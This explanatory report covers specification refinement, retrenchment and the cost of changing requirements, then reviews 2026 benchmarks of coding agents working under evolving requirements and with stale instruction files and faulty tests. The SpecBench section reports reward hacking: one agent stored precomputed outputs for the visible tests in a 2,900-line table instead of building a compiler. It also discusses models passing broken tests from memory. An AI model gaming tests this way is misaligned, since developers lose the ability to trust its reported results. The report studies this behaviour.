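| 12:00, 14:00, 15:00, 16:00 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If the program had to return some valid times, the rule strengthens the specification. The old version allowed every result that the new version allows. The developer must recheck the program because it might suggest 16:00. But another program that books the first suggested time can run unchanged, since it will still receive a time that fits the calendar.

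If the program had to return all valid times, the rule contradicts the old specification. No result for this Friday satisfies both versions, so the old program is certain to fail the new specification. Code that uses the list may also fail. Suppose a calendar display treats any time missing from the list as busy, which was correct while the list was complete. After the program is correctly updated, the display will show people as busy at 16:00 on Friday when they are free.

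An empty list always satisfies the "some" version, so a careful developer might add that the program must return at least one time whenever a valid one exists. With that clause, the rule becomes contradictory again. If only 16:00 is free on a Friday, the old specification requires the program to return 16:00 and the new one requires it to return an empty list.

A different specification could have accommodated the change. Parnas and Clements want a requirements document to list what is likely to change, and in an office the scheduling rules are an obvious candidate. If the program took the rules as an input and had to return all the meeting times that satisfied them, the Friday rule would be new data. The developer's proof would already cover this rule, because the proof would hold for any set of rules in the agreed form. This design still couldn't handle a limit of three meetings a week,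 since the program receives only one day's calendar.

### Retrenchment

Two specifications may agree in nearly every case even though neither refines the other. Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton introduced retrenchment in 1998 to relate such pairs formally. They intended it mainly for large industrial projects, where the people in charge may be unable to change an abstract specification just to make it refine neatly.

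Their standard example is the mismatch in the square-root program, where the specification uses whole numbers of unlimited size and the computer uses limited ones. No sensible refinement leads from one to the other. Writing the limits into the specification is easy for a single number, but Banach, Jeske and colleagues (2007) point out in *Retrenching the Purse* that with n quantities there is one case in which everything fits and roughly 2ⁿ − 1 in which something doesn't. For ten quantities, that means describing 1,023 overflow cases as well as the one that people care about.

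Retrenchment starts from the proof obligation for data refinement. Let u and v be the states of the abstract and concrete versions before an operation, u′ and v′ their states afterwards, i and j their inputs, and o and p their outputs. The retrieve relation, G, links concrete states to the abstract states they represent, as set(t) did when a list replaced a set. Whenever the two versions start in matching states and the concrete version takes a step, refinement requires that the abstract version be able to take a step that leaves them matching again.

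Banach and Poppleton, in *Retrenchment*, a short account from 1999, add two more predicates, here written as Within and Concedes:

G(u, v) ∧ Within(i, j, u, v) ∧ Concrete(v, j, v′, p) ⇒ for some u′ and o, Abstract(u, i, u′, o) ∧ (G(u′, v′) ∨ Concedes(u′, v′, o, p, …))

The Within clause limits the situations in which the developer has to prove anything. The Concedes clause describes what may happen instead when a step does not leave the states matching. If Within adds no restriction and Concedes is always false, the developer has only the ordinary refinement obligation to prove.

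Suppose a concrete counter can hold at most 2,147,483,647. G requires the abstract and concrete counters to be equal, and Within requires both to receive the same number to add. The concession is that the sum was too big, and the concrete counter kept its old value and reported an overflow. If both counters are at 2,147,483,640 and each receives 10, the abstract counter moves to 2,147,483,650, while the concrete one stays at 2,147,483,640 and reports an overflow. G is now false, but the concession is true, so the developer can discharge the obligation.

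Banach and colleagues say that "the typical guarantees offered by refinement are forfeit". After the overflow, the two counters differ by 10. If somebody then adds 5, the obligation does not apply, because it assumes that the counters match beforehand. They may never match again, and the proof does not cover anything that follows. The concession can also be too permissive. If a developer sets it to "true", the obligation requires only that the abstract version could have taken some step.

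For the Friday rule, retrenchment works rather better. Banach and colleagues' later version of the obligation also lets a developer state how the outputs should correspond in the normal case. Here the two lists should be equal, and the concession would be "the day is Friday, and the new list is the old one without the starts after 15:00". The function keeps no state between calls, so a concession on Friday does not affect Monday. The owner of the calendar display can see from that one sentence which days need attention.

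Banach and colleagues' main case study is Mondex, an electronic purse that a part of NatWest Bank developed in the mid-1990s. Purses paid one another by exchanging messages, so a flaw could have let people create money. The developers wrote an abstract model in which a transfer happens in a single step, and more concrete models that include the exchange of messages. They proved by hand that the concrete models refined the abstract one. A transfer could lose value but not create it, and the purse accounted for all losses. Mondex reached level 6 of the European security standard ITSEC, the highest rating any product had achieved.

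The developers could get a refinement only by leaving some real requirements out of the formal models, and they dealt with those separately, as the standard allowed. Banach and colleagues examine one difficulty that arises when somebody checks the balance of a purse in the middle of a transfer. The abstract model treats the transfer as a single step, so the balance that a real purse reports may not match the abstract one. With retrenchment, developers can include the balance enquiry in the formal development and describe the mismatch as a concession.

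Once the problem was clear, Banach and colleagues also solved it without retrenchment, using a more general form of refinement. They then found a kind of refinement proof for Mondex that people had long thought impossible. This suggests that retrenchment is as useful for locating a disagreement between two models as for accommodating it.

### How much work should a small change cause?

Dix (1989), in *Software engineering implications for formal refinement*, proposes that when a development includes proofs, a small change in requirements should need only small amendments to the code and intermediate specifications, and the result should still be correct. Dix calls this proportional effort and concedes that nobody can achieve it completely, because a decision that suited the original requirements may conflict with the new ones.

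Rework spreads from one module to another when the second relies on details that the first one's requirements leave open. Suppose a slot finder may return valid times in any order, and its programmer happens to make it return the earliest first. The programmer of a booking module notices this and has the module book the first time on the list as the earliest. The combination is correct. But if the slot finder's requirements change and its new version sorts times differently, somebody has to redo the booking module too, even though its own requirements haven't changed. Dix warns that, in the worst case, one such change forces people to rework the entire system.

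Dix's remedy is to write a separate specification for each interface, containing only what one module may assume about another. The slot finder must refine that specification, and the booking module must work with anything that refines it. As long as a new slot finder still refines the specification, the booking module doesn't need to be rechecked. If the booking team needs sorted times, it has to negotiate for them and have the promise written into the interface, where everyone can see it. The designers still have to guess which changes are likely, and one they didn't foresee, such as the "all times" version of the Friday rule, can break the interface.

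AI has sharply reduced the cost of one part of this work, writing the proofs. Agents proved the VeriContest theorems for about $1.35 each. At that rate, if a change invalidated 50 proofs of similar size, redoing them would cost less than $70. A team could afford to run every proof again after every change, and the failures would show which parts of the program the change had affected. The modules would still need formal specifications, and larger systems may cost far more to verify than short competition programs.

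Some broken proofs can be repaired with a small, simple edit. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* tests whether proofs still work after programs are reorganised without changing their specifications. For 139 failures that suited a simple repair, the researchers tried adding the name of a helper function to a proof command. This fixed 109 of them, including 51 of 54 reference proofs and 58 of 85 proofs written by language models. The median repair changed two words or symbols on one line. These were the easier failures, and none involved a change in what the program was required to do.

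*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a change to the requirements of CertiGC, a verified garbage collector. A garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer needs. The original proof did not cover data that a program can modify after creating it. Such modifications can make an older object point to a younger one, which the collector must take into account. OpenAI's Codex helped repair the proofs and the mathematical models for the extended collector until the proof assistant Rocq accepted the final theorem.

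The paper describes this as supervised maintenance and does not claim that Codex worked autonomously. Part of the aim was to state the final theorem correctly, and Rocq could not check whether it was. The Mondex team had the same experience long before AI. According to Banach and colleagues, most of the effort went into formulating the specification, the invariants, the security properties and the proof obligations, not into the proof itself. If that is typical, an automatic prover can remove the smaller part of the work but leave the larger part almost unchanged.

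When a requirement changes, a team must also decide what the model may edit. A ban on editing the theorem, like the one in the VeriContest work, cannot hold when the specification itself has to change. *CAPRI* (2026), a system for the proof assistant Isabelle, sets narrower limits. For each repair, a contract identifies the text the model must not touch and the region of the proof it may edit, and a separate program checks that the repair stayed within those limits. If Isabelle accepts a proof but the model has edited protected text, *CAPRI* counts the repair as a "false success". Its benchmark has only 12 tasks, all proof repairs, but a team could apply the same idea to specifications by authorising an agent to edit one named clause.

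The prover could then help with the new clause. Before anybody changes the code, an agent can try to prove that the new specification refines the old one (S ⊑ S′). If it succeeds, code that relied on S can safely use any program that meets S′. If it finds a counterexample, such as the Friday on which only 16:00 is free, the team can show that case to the customer.

Regenerating a whole program may take almost no work, but Dix also asked for small amendments. A developer can add the Friday rule by editing two lines and leave the rest of the program as it was, whereas a model that regenerates the program can change anything the specification leaves open. Users who relied only on what S guaranteed are safe if the new specification strengthens S and somebody has proved the new program correct. But a spreadsheet that depended on the times arriving in order may break, because S did not specify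 the order.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, try to combine the two approaches. Their system keeps a structured plain-language description of an existing codebase and tests it by rebuilding the source code from the description alone. When someone requests a change, the system updates the code and the description together so that they stay consistent. The researchers call the rebuilding step a proof that the code and description are equivalent. By the standards of the refinement calculus, it is strong evidence at best, because a plain-language description has no weakest precondition. The system does keep the existing code, however, so the times on the list stay in the same order.

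## How well do coding agents keep up with changing requirements?

Coding agents usually implement a new requirement correctly when it arrives, but they often leave another requirement broken or unfinished. Three benchmarks from 2026 test this by having an agent write a program in stages, building on its own earlier work. In the latest, from October, the best model completed 72% of the tasks, but it needed reports of its mistakes to do so.

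### The same requirements, given in three ways

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks in 34 open-source projects. Each task has one overall goal and two to eight stages. In a task for the drawing program Excalidraw, the user first asks for a menu called Grow. The user then asks for the menu to create a new shape joined to the old one by an arrow, and for the arrow to reroute when someone drags either shape. Later stages add shape conversion, blur effects and clipping, and every earlier requirement still applies.

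Twelve models attempted each task in three ways:

- **Upfront:** the agent receives all the requirements at once and works in a single session.
- **In stages:** the agent receives the requests one at a time and responds once to each.
- **In stages with corrections:** another model also tells the agent what is going wrong, and the agent may revise its work up to twice per stage.

A run succeeds only if the final program meets every requirement and the project's original features still work. The final tests are the same in all three conditions. This table shows the success rates for five of the models and for all 12 together:

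| Model | Upfront | In stages | In stages with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

The upfront condition is somewhat artificial, because few users could have written the complete list at the start. Feng and colleagues examined the 147 groups of requirements that arrive after the first stage and judged that 85 depended on information that was not available earlier, such as a new wish or something the user discovered by trying the program. In 42 groups, earlier requests hinted at the new requirements, but only 16 of those were clear enough for an agent to build early without much risk. Agents built the requirements before the user asked for them in about a quarter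 of their attempts at those 16 groups, and in one of 956 attempts at the 85 groups that needed new information.

### Repairs and regressions

When a request contained new information, the agents implemented it on their first response 77.3% of the time. In about one in ten of those successes, some other requirement was still unmet.

The agents were much worse at repairing a stage that had failed. Only 15.4% of 733 failed stages were fully correct after two corrections, and most of those repairs came after the first correction. However, this figure makes repair look harder than it was on most tasks. A stage counts as repaired only if everything requested so far works, so one unrepaired fault makes every later stage fail too. Nine TypeScript tasks account for 354 of the failed stages, and the agents repaired only 14 of those stages. On the other tasks, they repaired 99 of 379, or 26%. Each correction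 also mentioned at most two problems, even if there were more.

Regressions were less common. Feng and colleagues found 642 cases in which a requirement passed its tests and could be checked again at a later stage. The requirement later failed in 73 of them (11.4%). The models differed widely. GPT-6 Astra had no regressions in 57 cases, while Grok 4.6 had 13 in 46. In one run, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage of a chat program, then introduced an error in the second that stopped the program from working. It then added features for four more stages without fixing the error.

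In 75.3% of the runs that failed even with corrections, the agent either never tried the feature as a user would or tested a substitute for it. For example, one agent ran a passing test on an internal routine for merging data, but the live service was still running the old code, so the user's complaint was still valid.

### Why did staged requests work better?

Giving the requirements in stages raised the overall success rate by 11.3 percentage points over giving them all at once. There are at least four possible explanations:

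- **Focus:** the agent can concentrate on one job. Some of the full lists combine jobs that have little to do with each other. One task asks for checks on a web server's modules and also for a function that formats lengths of time.
- **Extra turns:** each new request brings the agent back to its code, so it has another chance to notice a mistake.
- **More work:** the agents processed an average of 12.1 million tokens per run in stages, compared with 6.9 million upfront. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes.
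- **Hints:** before sending each request, the system tested the program and left out anything that already worked. The request therefore told the agent what was still missing.

The data give some evidence that the amount of work is not the main explanation. GPT-6 Astra used 5.3 times as many tokens in stages as upfront and Grok 4.6 used 1.2 times as many, yet both gained 9.8 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash also used about 1.2 times as many and gained 19.7 points.

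The experiment cannot separate the other three explanations, because focus, turns and hints all changed together. A useful comparison would give an agent the full list at the start, then the same number of extra turns in which the user only asks it to check its work. If the agent did as well as it does when it gets the list in stages, the extra turns would be enough to explain the gain.

With staging, success rose from 45.8% to 73.3% on the JavaScript tasks but fell from 12.0% to 10.2% on the TypeScript ones. The overall result differs from that of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which found that spreading information over several turns can sharply reduce a model's performance. The difference may be because each request in FeatureLoop describes something the agent can build and test before the next one arrives.

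Corrections added another 12.4 points, but some of the individual improvements were luck. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without corrections and succeeded when they were available. In 57 of these, the successful run never received a correction, so corrections can explain at most 62 of the improvements. Luck also works in the other direction, and 28 cases went from success to failure. The average gain is therefore still good evidence that corrections help.

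### When a new requirement overturns an old one

FeatureLoop only adds requirements, so each new specification strengthens the one before it. An agent can keep all its old tests, and if one fails, something has gone wrong. Real users also change their minds, and then a failing test may be out of date.

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes changes that conflict with earlier requirements. In one task, the agent builds a tool that processes data files and stores checksums, short codes used to detect whether a file has changed. The user first asks for one type of checksum, kept in separate files. In round 5, the user asks for a different type, kept in a single list, and in round 10 for new field names in that list. No program can satisfy both the old and the new format, so the researchers replace the tests for the old one. The agent has to work out which of its earlier decisions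 the change affects, and everything else the user has asked for must still work.

The benchmark, published in May, has 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total. In 110 of the rounds, the user corrects or overturns something from earlier. Only three tasks, with 22 rounds between them, are mainly about changing the specification. The other tasks involve building a system, improving one or moving an old one to new technology.

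Shen and colleagues tested 13 agents in two ways. In the main test, an agent works through a task on its own code and stops at the first round it fails, and all the remaining rounds count as failures. It has four attempts, and a round counts as passed if any attempt passes it. In the other test, the researchers supply a correct solution to all the earlier rounds, and the agent has one attempt at the next round. These are the results for the four agents that did best in the main test:

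| Agent | Score on its own code | Score from a correct starting point | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% | 15.4% |

Twelve of the 13 agents did better from a correct starting point, by 22 to 40 points. The gap also grew during a task. From a correct starting point, the average score stayed between 52% and 57% in rounds 3 to 8. On the agents' own code, the average fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5 and 15.8% in round 8. It was 7.7% in round 10, though only five tasks are that long.

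Shen and colleagues conclude that problems in the agents' accumulated code cause much of this decline. The scoring rule would produce a decline anyway. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each round, and no accumulated problems at all, would still be in the running after five rounds only 33% of the time, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. A better guide is how often the agents passed a round after passing the one before, which can be calculated from the published averages:

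| Round | Passed on own code | Share of those still in the running that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 36.4% | 78% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 22.8% | 85% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 93% |

By this measure, the agents that survived did not get worse over the first five rounds. They were probably the stronger agents working on the easier tasks, so this does not show that accumulated code is harmless. Researchers could measure any harm by giving the same agent the same round twice, starting once from its own code that has passed so far and once from the correct solution.

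It is also unclear whether overturning a requirement is harder for agents than adding one. In the first three rounds, agents passed 43.2% of the rounds that only added something, 31.9% of those with a correction and 25.0% of those that overturned an earlier decision. The opening round may explain part of this gap, because it has the highest pass rate and no earlier request to overturn. In rounds 4 to 6, all three rates were about 24%. When agents failed a round that overturned something, they had left the old behaviour in place in 14.9% of cases, but much more often they had not done what the user asked.

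Of the four kinds of task, agents scored lowest on those about changing specifications, with an average of 21.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.7%, GPT-5.5 scored 33.3% and seven agents scored 0%. There were only three of these tasks, so one success or failure makes a large difference.

### Does the code itself deteriorate?

A program can pass its tests and still become harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. An agent writes the first version from scratch. At each later stage, it sees the new specification and its own code, but none of the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. It must then add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that designed its code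 specifically for Python will have to rewrite much of it.

The benchmark, first released in March, uses two measures of quality. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It depends on cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which counts the independent paths through a function:

mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

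Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a CC of 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 in total. The erosion is therefore 200/400, or 0.5, and it rises if the agent keeps adding cases to the large function.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

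Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with almost identical pieces of code, when one shared function would have been enough.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| | Agents' programs | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
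| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

The verbosity comparison is slightly biased against the agents, because the researchers designed the 137 patterns to catch wasteful code that agents write. The comparison over time is also rough, since a benchmark stage may involve a very different amount of work from the interval between two versions of a real project.

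No agent passed every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result of the 15 models, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. It passed 28.1% of the stages when tests from earlier stages were left out, and 66.8% when only tests of the central features counted. The strictest score is low partly because the hidden tests cover unusual cases that the agent has to infer from the specification.

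Erosion does not seem to explain these failures, since its correlation with passing the next stage was only −0.02. Program length was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.21, and longer programs also made the next stage more expensive. However, the problems have only three to eight stages, and poorly organised code may do more damage over several years of changes.

Across the models, prompts that asked for better code produced cleaner code at first, but it then deteriorated at about the same rate as code written without them. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

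### When specification files fall behind the code

Keeping requirements in a file may help an agent keep track of them. In four of the *EVOCODE-BENCH* tasks, the lasting requirements are in a project document, and the agent may be told only that the document has changed. The agents averaged 50.1% on these tasks and about 21% on the others. Four tasks are too few to show that the document made the difference. The researchers also kept the documents up to date, which real teams may not do.

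Many projects have a context file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which an agent reads at the start of every session. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared such files with the code in 3,346 open-source projects. They checked two kinds of statement:

- **Locations:** the files made 41,090 statements about where something is, such as which folder holds the database code. The researchers estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the README files that projects write for people. When a change to the code made a statement out of date, developers eventually corrected it 61% of the time, usually as part of the same change.
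- **Rules:** the files contained 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of these, or 18%, on the day somebody wrote them, and nearly all of the 33 stayed broken.

Jackson and Zave would call a statement about a location indicative, because it describes how things are, and a rule optative, because it describes how people want them to be. A wrong location is an error in the file, but when code breaks a rule, the code may be at fault, because the rule may still describe what the team wants. An agent that finds such code cannot easily tell whether the team has abandoned the rule or has not yet enforced it.

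With an error rate of 2.2% per statement and an average of about 12 statements per project, roughly a quarter of projects would have at least one error if the errors were spread evenly. An earlier study cited by Ghimire and Damian found a similar share, with outdated references to code in 23% of 356 projects. Neither study checked statements about what the software should do, which are much harder to test automatically.

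Developers often update these files. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 67% of the context files for Claude Code had changed more than once. But even a small error can matter, because agents usually follow a written instruction when it conflicts with the existing code, as Zhu and colleagues found. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that they do so even when the instruction is out of date.

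*Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which outdated documents led agents to write conflicting code at least twice. In one case, a game's combat specification still referred to data fields the developers had replaced. The agent followed it and connected the damage calculations to the old system.

Teams can avoid outdated specifications by deleting each one once its feature is finished. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes Kiro as working this way. But the next agent then has no record of what the team intended. If a team keeps its specifications, somebody has to keep comparing them with the code. Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners mostly did this when they completed a change, not at intervals afterwards. Practitioners also used specifications mainly for new features, so a later bug fix could easily change the code and leave the specification as it was.

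The project in *Codified Context* now has a program that warns the agent when someone has changed the code without updating the matching specification. The agent can't tell from the warning whether the code or the specification is right. If a bug fix changes how damage works in the game, the specification may need updating, or the fix may have broken a rule that the designers still want.

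## In what sense can generated software not be verified against a fixed specification?

Anyone with a precise specification can check a program against it, regardless of who or what wrote the program or how often the request has changed since. People who call software built from changing intent unverifiable usually mean that the specification is missing, out of date or possibly wrong. These are separate problems, and only an out-of-date specification is purely a matter of upkeep.

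### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

Suppose a coding agent has written the zoo's turnstile software, and somebody asks the manager to show that it works. She may be unable to because she never decided what she wanted. If she has no view on whether a visitor may use a credit left over from yesterday, nobody can say whether the program handles it correctly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, observes that people often cannot state all their expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. While the question about credits stays open, nobody can verify the program's handling of them, even in principle, because there is no right answer to check against. This limit applies only to that question. The manager has decided that nobody gets in without paying, so a developer can verify that requirement today.

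She may instead have had a good specification that became outdated when the zoo introduced season tickets. Somebody now has to write a new version, which takes work but is possible. Meanwhile, a developer can still check the program against the old version.

Even if the specification is complete and up to date, only the manager can confirm that it describes what she wants. This is also a limit in principle, because a proof compares a program with a text, and her wishes are not a text.

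In all three situations, a developer can establish a dated claim, such as that version 12 of the program meets version 4 of the specification under certain assumptions about the world. That claim remains true even if people later change their minds about what they want the program to do.

*The Verification Horizon* also appeals to Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in some specified way. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as one that computes integer square roots. A developer who uses refinement builds the program and its proof together, so she never has to analyse an arbitrary program.

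### A dispute from 1979

Computer scientists argued about most of this long before language models wrote code. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". Their main argument was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, rework it and use it, whereas nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program.

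Two of their other arguments concern intent. The first is that a requirement is informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. The second is that the specifications of real systems "vary daily or hourly", whereas an algorithm's specification may last for centuries. They saw no reason to think a changed program would be easier to verify than the original.

The journal printed replies that November, under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). One correspondent, a supporter of verification, accepted the informal step and separated checking a program against its specification from checking the specification against what users want. A developer can prove that a program satisfies its specification, but "we have no way of proving what users want". A verified program might still send somebody a cheque for $0.00 because its specification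 didn't forbid it. The correspondent concluded that people need both kinds of check. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, wrote that a verifier could only compare one encoding of the specification with another, never with the intentions behind them, and concluded that verifiers would end up as a historical curiosity.

The correspondent made the stronger argument about change. If a developer changes one subroutine, the others keep their specifications and proofs, because monotonicity guarantees this in the refinement calculus. In another reply, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared testing to geometry before Euclid, when geometers could only try out a theorem on some diagrams.

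The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no proof can guarantee what a running program will do, because that is a physical process. Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that nobody in the field claimed to offer such a guarantee. Fetzer answered that he was attacking the false belief that verification could guarantee performance, and that he had never called verification useless.

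In the notation C, P ⊢ S, Fetzer's point is that C describes a real computer and might be false. That is correct, but it applies equally to every program, so it gives no special reason to doubt generated software. In his reply, he also wrote that some cruise missiles could reprogram themselves in flight, and that the only way to verify those programs would be to establish their correctness during construction. He sarcastically invited his critics to ride along and try. Systems such as Refine4LLM now establish correctness during construction for short programs.

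De Millo and colleagues were wrong that for a real program the message "will never read 'VERIFIED'". By 2009, researchers had verified seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is half a working day per line of code, so De Millo and colleagues had a point about the effort involved.

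They also held that a proof is worthless unless people derive the specification and the program independently. This claim is too strong, because in refinement the program comes directly from the specification and the proofs still catch errors. Independence matters more for checking the specification, since a model that misinterprets a request can repeat the mistake in both the specification and the program.

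### What a fixed set of tests gets wrong

Most teams check generated code with tests, which act as a partial specification. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show that such a specification can be badly wrong even when the intent behind it has not changed.

The benchmark SWE-bench uses problems that developers of open-source Python projects have already solved. An agent receives the original problem report and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the agent's change solves the problem and leaves other features working. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

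OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second look at 138 of the 500, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem description did not mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description did not ask for.
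- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One report is a request for a tool to include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer happened to choose, so an agent could produce perfect diagrams and still fail because it called its function something else. In another case, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

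OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest.

The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of Verified. It withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, a date given by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. The faults fall into four groups:

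| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| The tests require implementation details that the description does not mention | Valid programs fail |
| The description omits behaviour that the tests check and an agent could not reasonably infer | Valid programs fail |
| The description misleads the agent or contradicts the tests | Programs that follow the description fail |
| The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete programs pass |

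The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

Tests are stronger than the request if they reject valid programs, and weaker if they accept incomplete ones. The same set of tests can be both, for example if it requires a specific function name but never runs the function on an empty file. Wrongly accepted programs are harder to notice because developers usually investigate failures but have little reason to investigate successes. The February audit was also poorly suited to finding them because it examined only problems that a model often failed. In the later audit, the engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents judged them to be the main fault in 4.1%.

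Models can also pass broken tests. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and memory may explain others, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Once a fixed set of tests and its solutions are public, models can get better at passing the tests without getting better at programming.

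The programs could still be checked. The tests gave definite results, but they checked for something slightly different from what was in the description. OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions, and not to define a standard for every possible solution. The mismatch existed from when the description was first paired with the tests, so it is a failure of validation, not maintenance. In 2024, three expert reviewers per problem still missed some of these mismatches.

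### When the tests become the target

A coding agent that can see the tests will keep changing its program until they pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied what this does to the rest of the program's behaviour. They gave agents 30 large tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that mostly tried one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would, and required nothing beyond the specification. The measure was

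gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and the code failed when a single query needed all three.

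Large gaps were more common on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the newest models would probably do better than those in this study, which included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. An agent computed the right outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

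Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well without achieving the purpose of the score, but they found few deliberate tricks like the table. Most gaps came from features that did not work together, and some agents may have found the combinations too difficult. Giving the agents visible tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task.

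The refinement calculus assumes that the implementer has no preference among the programs the specification permits, so it does not account for this kind of pressure. A proof covers every permitted input, so it holds whatever her reasons for choosing a program, but evidence from tests depends on how she arrived at it.

Suppose that a faulty program goes wrong on 5% of inputs. Its chance of passing 59 randomly chosen tests, the average number of visible tests in *SpecBench*, is

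0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

So if a developer writes one program and it passes, she has fairly good evidence that it is not as faulty as that. But suppose that an agent generates 100 such programs independently and keeps one that passes. The chance that at least one of the faulty programs gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The tests are the same in both cases, but after the search a pass tells the developer almost nothing.

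The same pressure can lead an agent to exploit a gap in a formal specification. An empty list satisfied the flawed specification for common elements and is also the easiest answer to prove correct, so an agent rewarded for quick proofs would have a strong incentive to return it.

*The Verification Horizon* describes a similar effect in training, where a model learns to write more of the wrong programs that a check accepts and to avoid the valid programs that it rejects. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed check stays effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep improving their checks. They can do this without changing the specification, by writing new tests for it. In *SpecBench*, the hidden tests came from the same specification as the visible ones.

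### Practical answers

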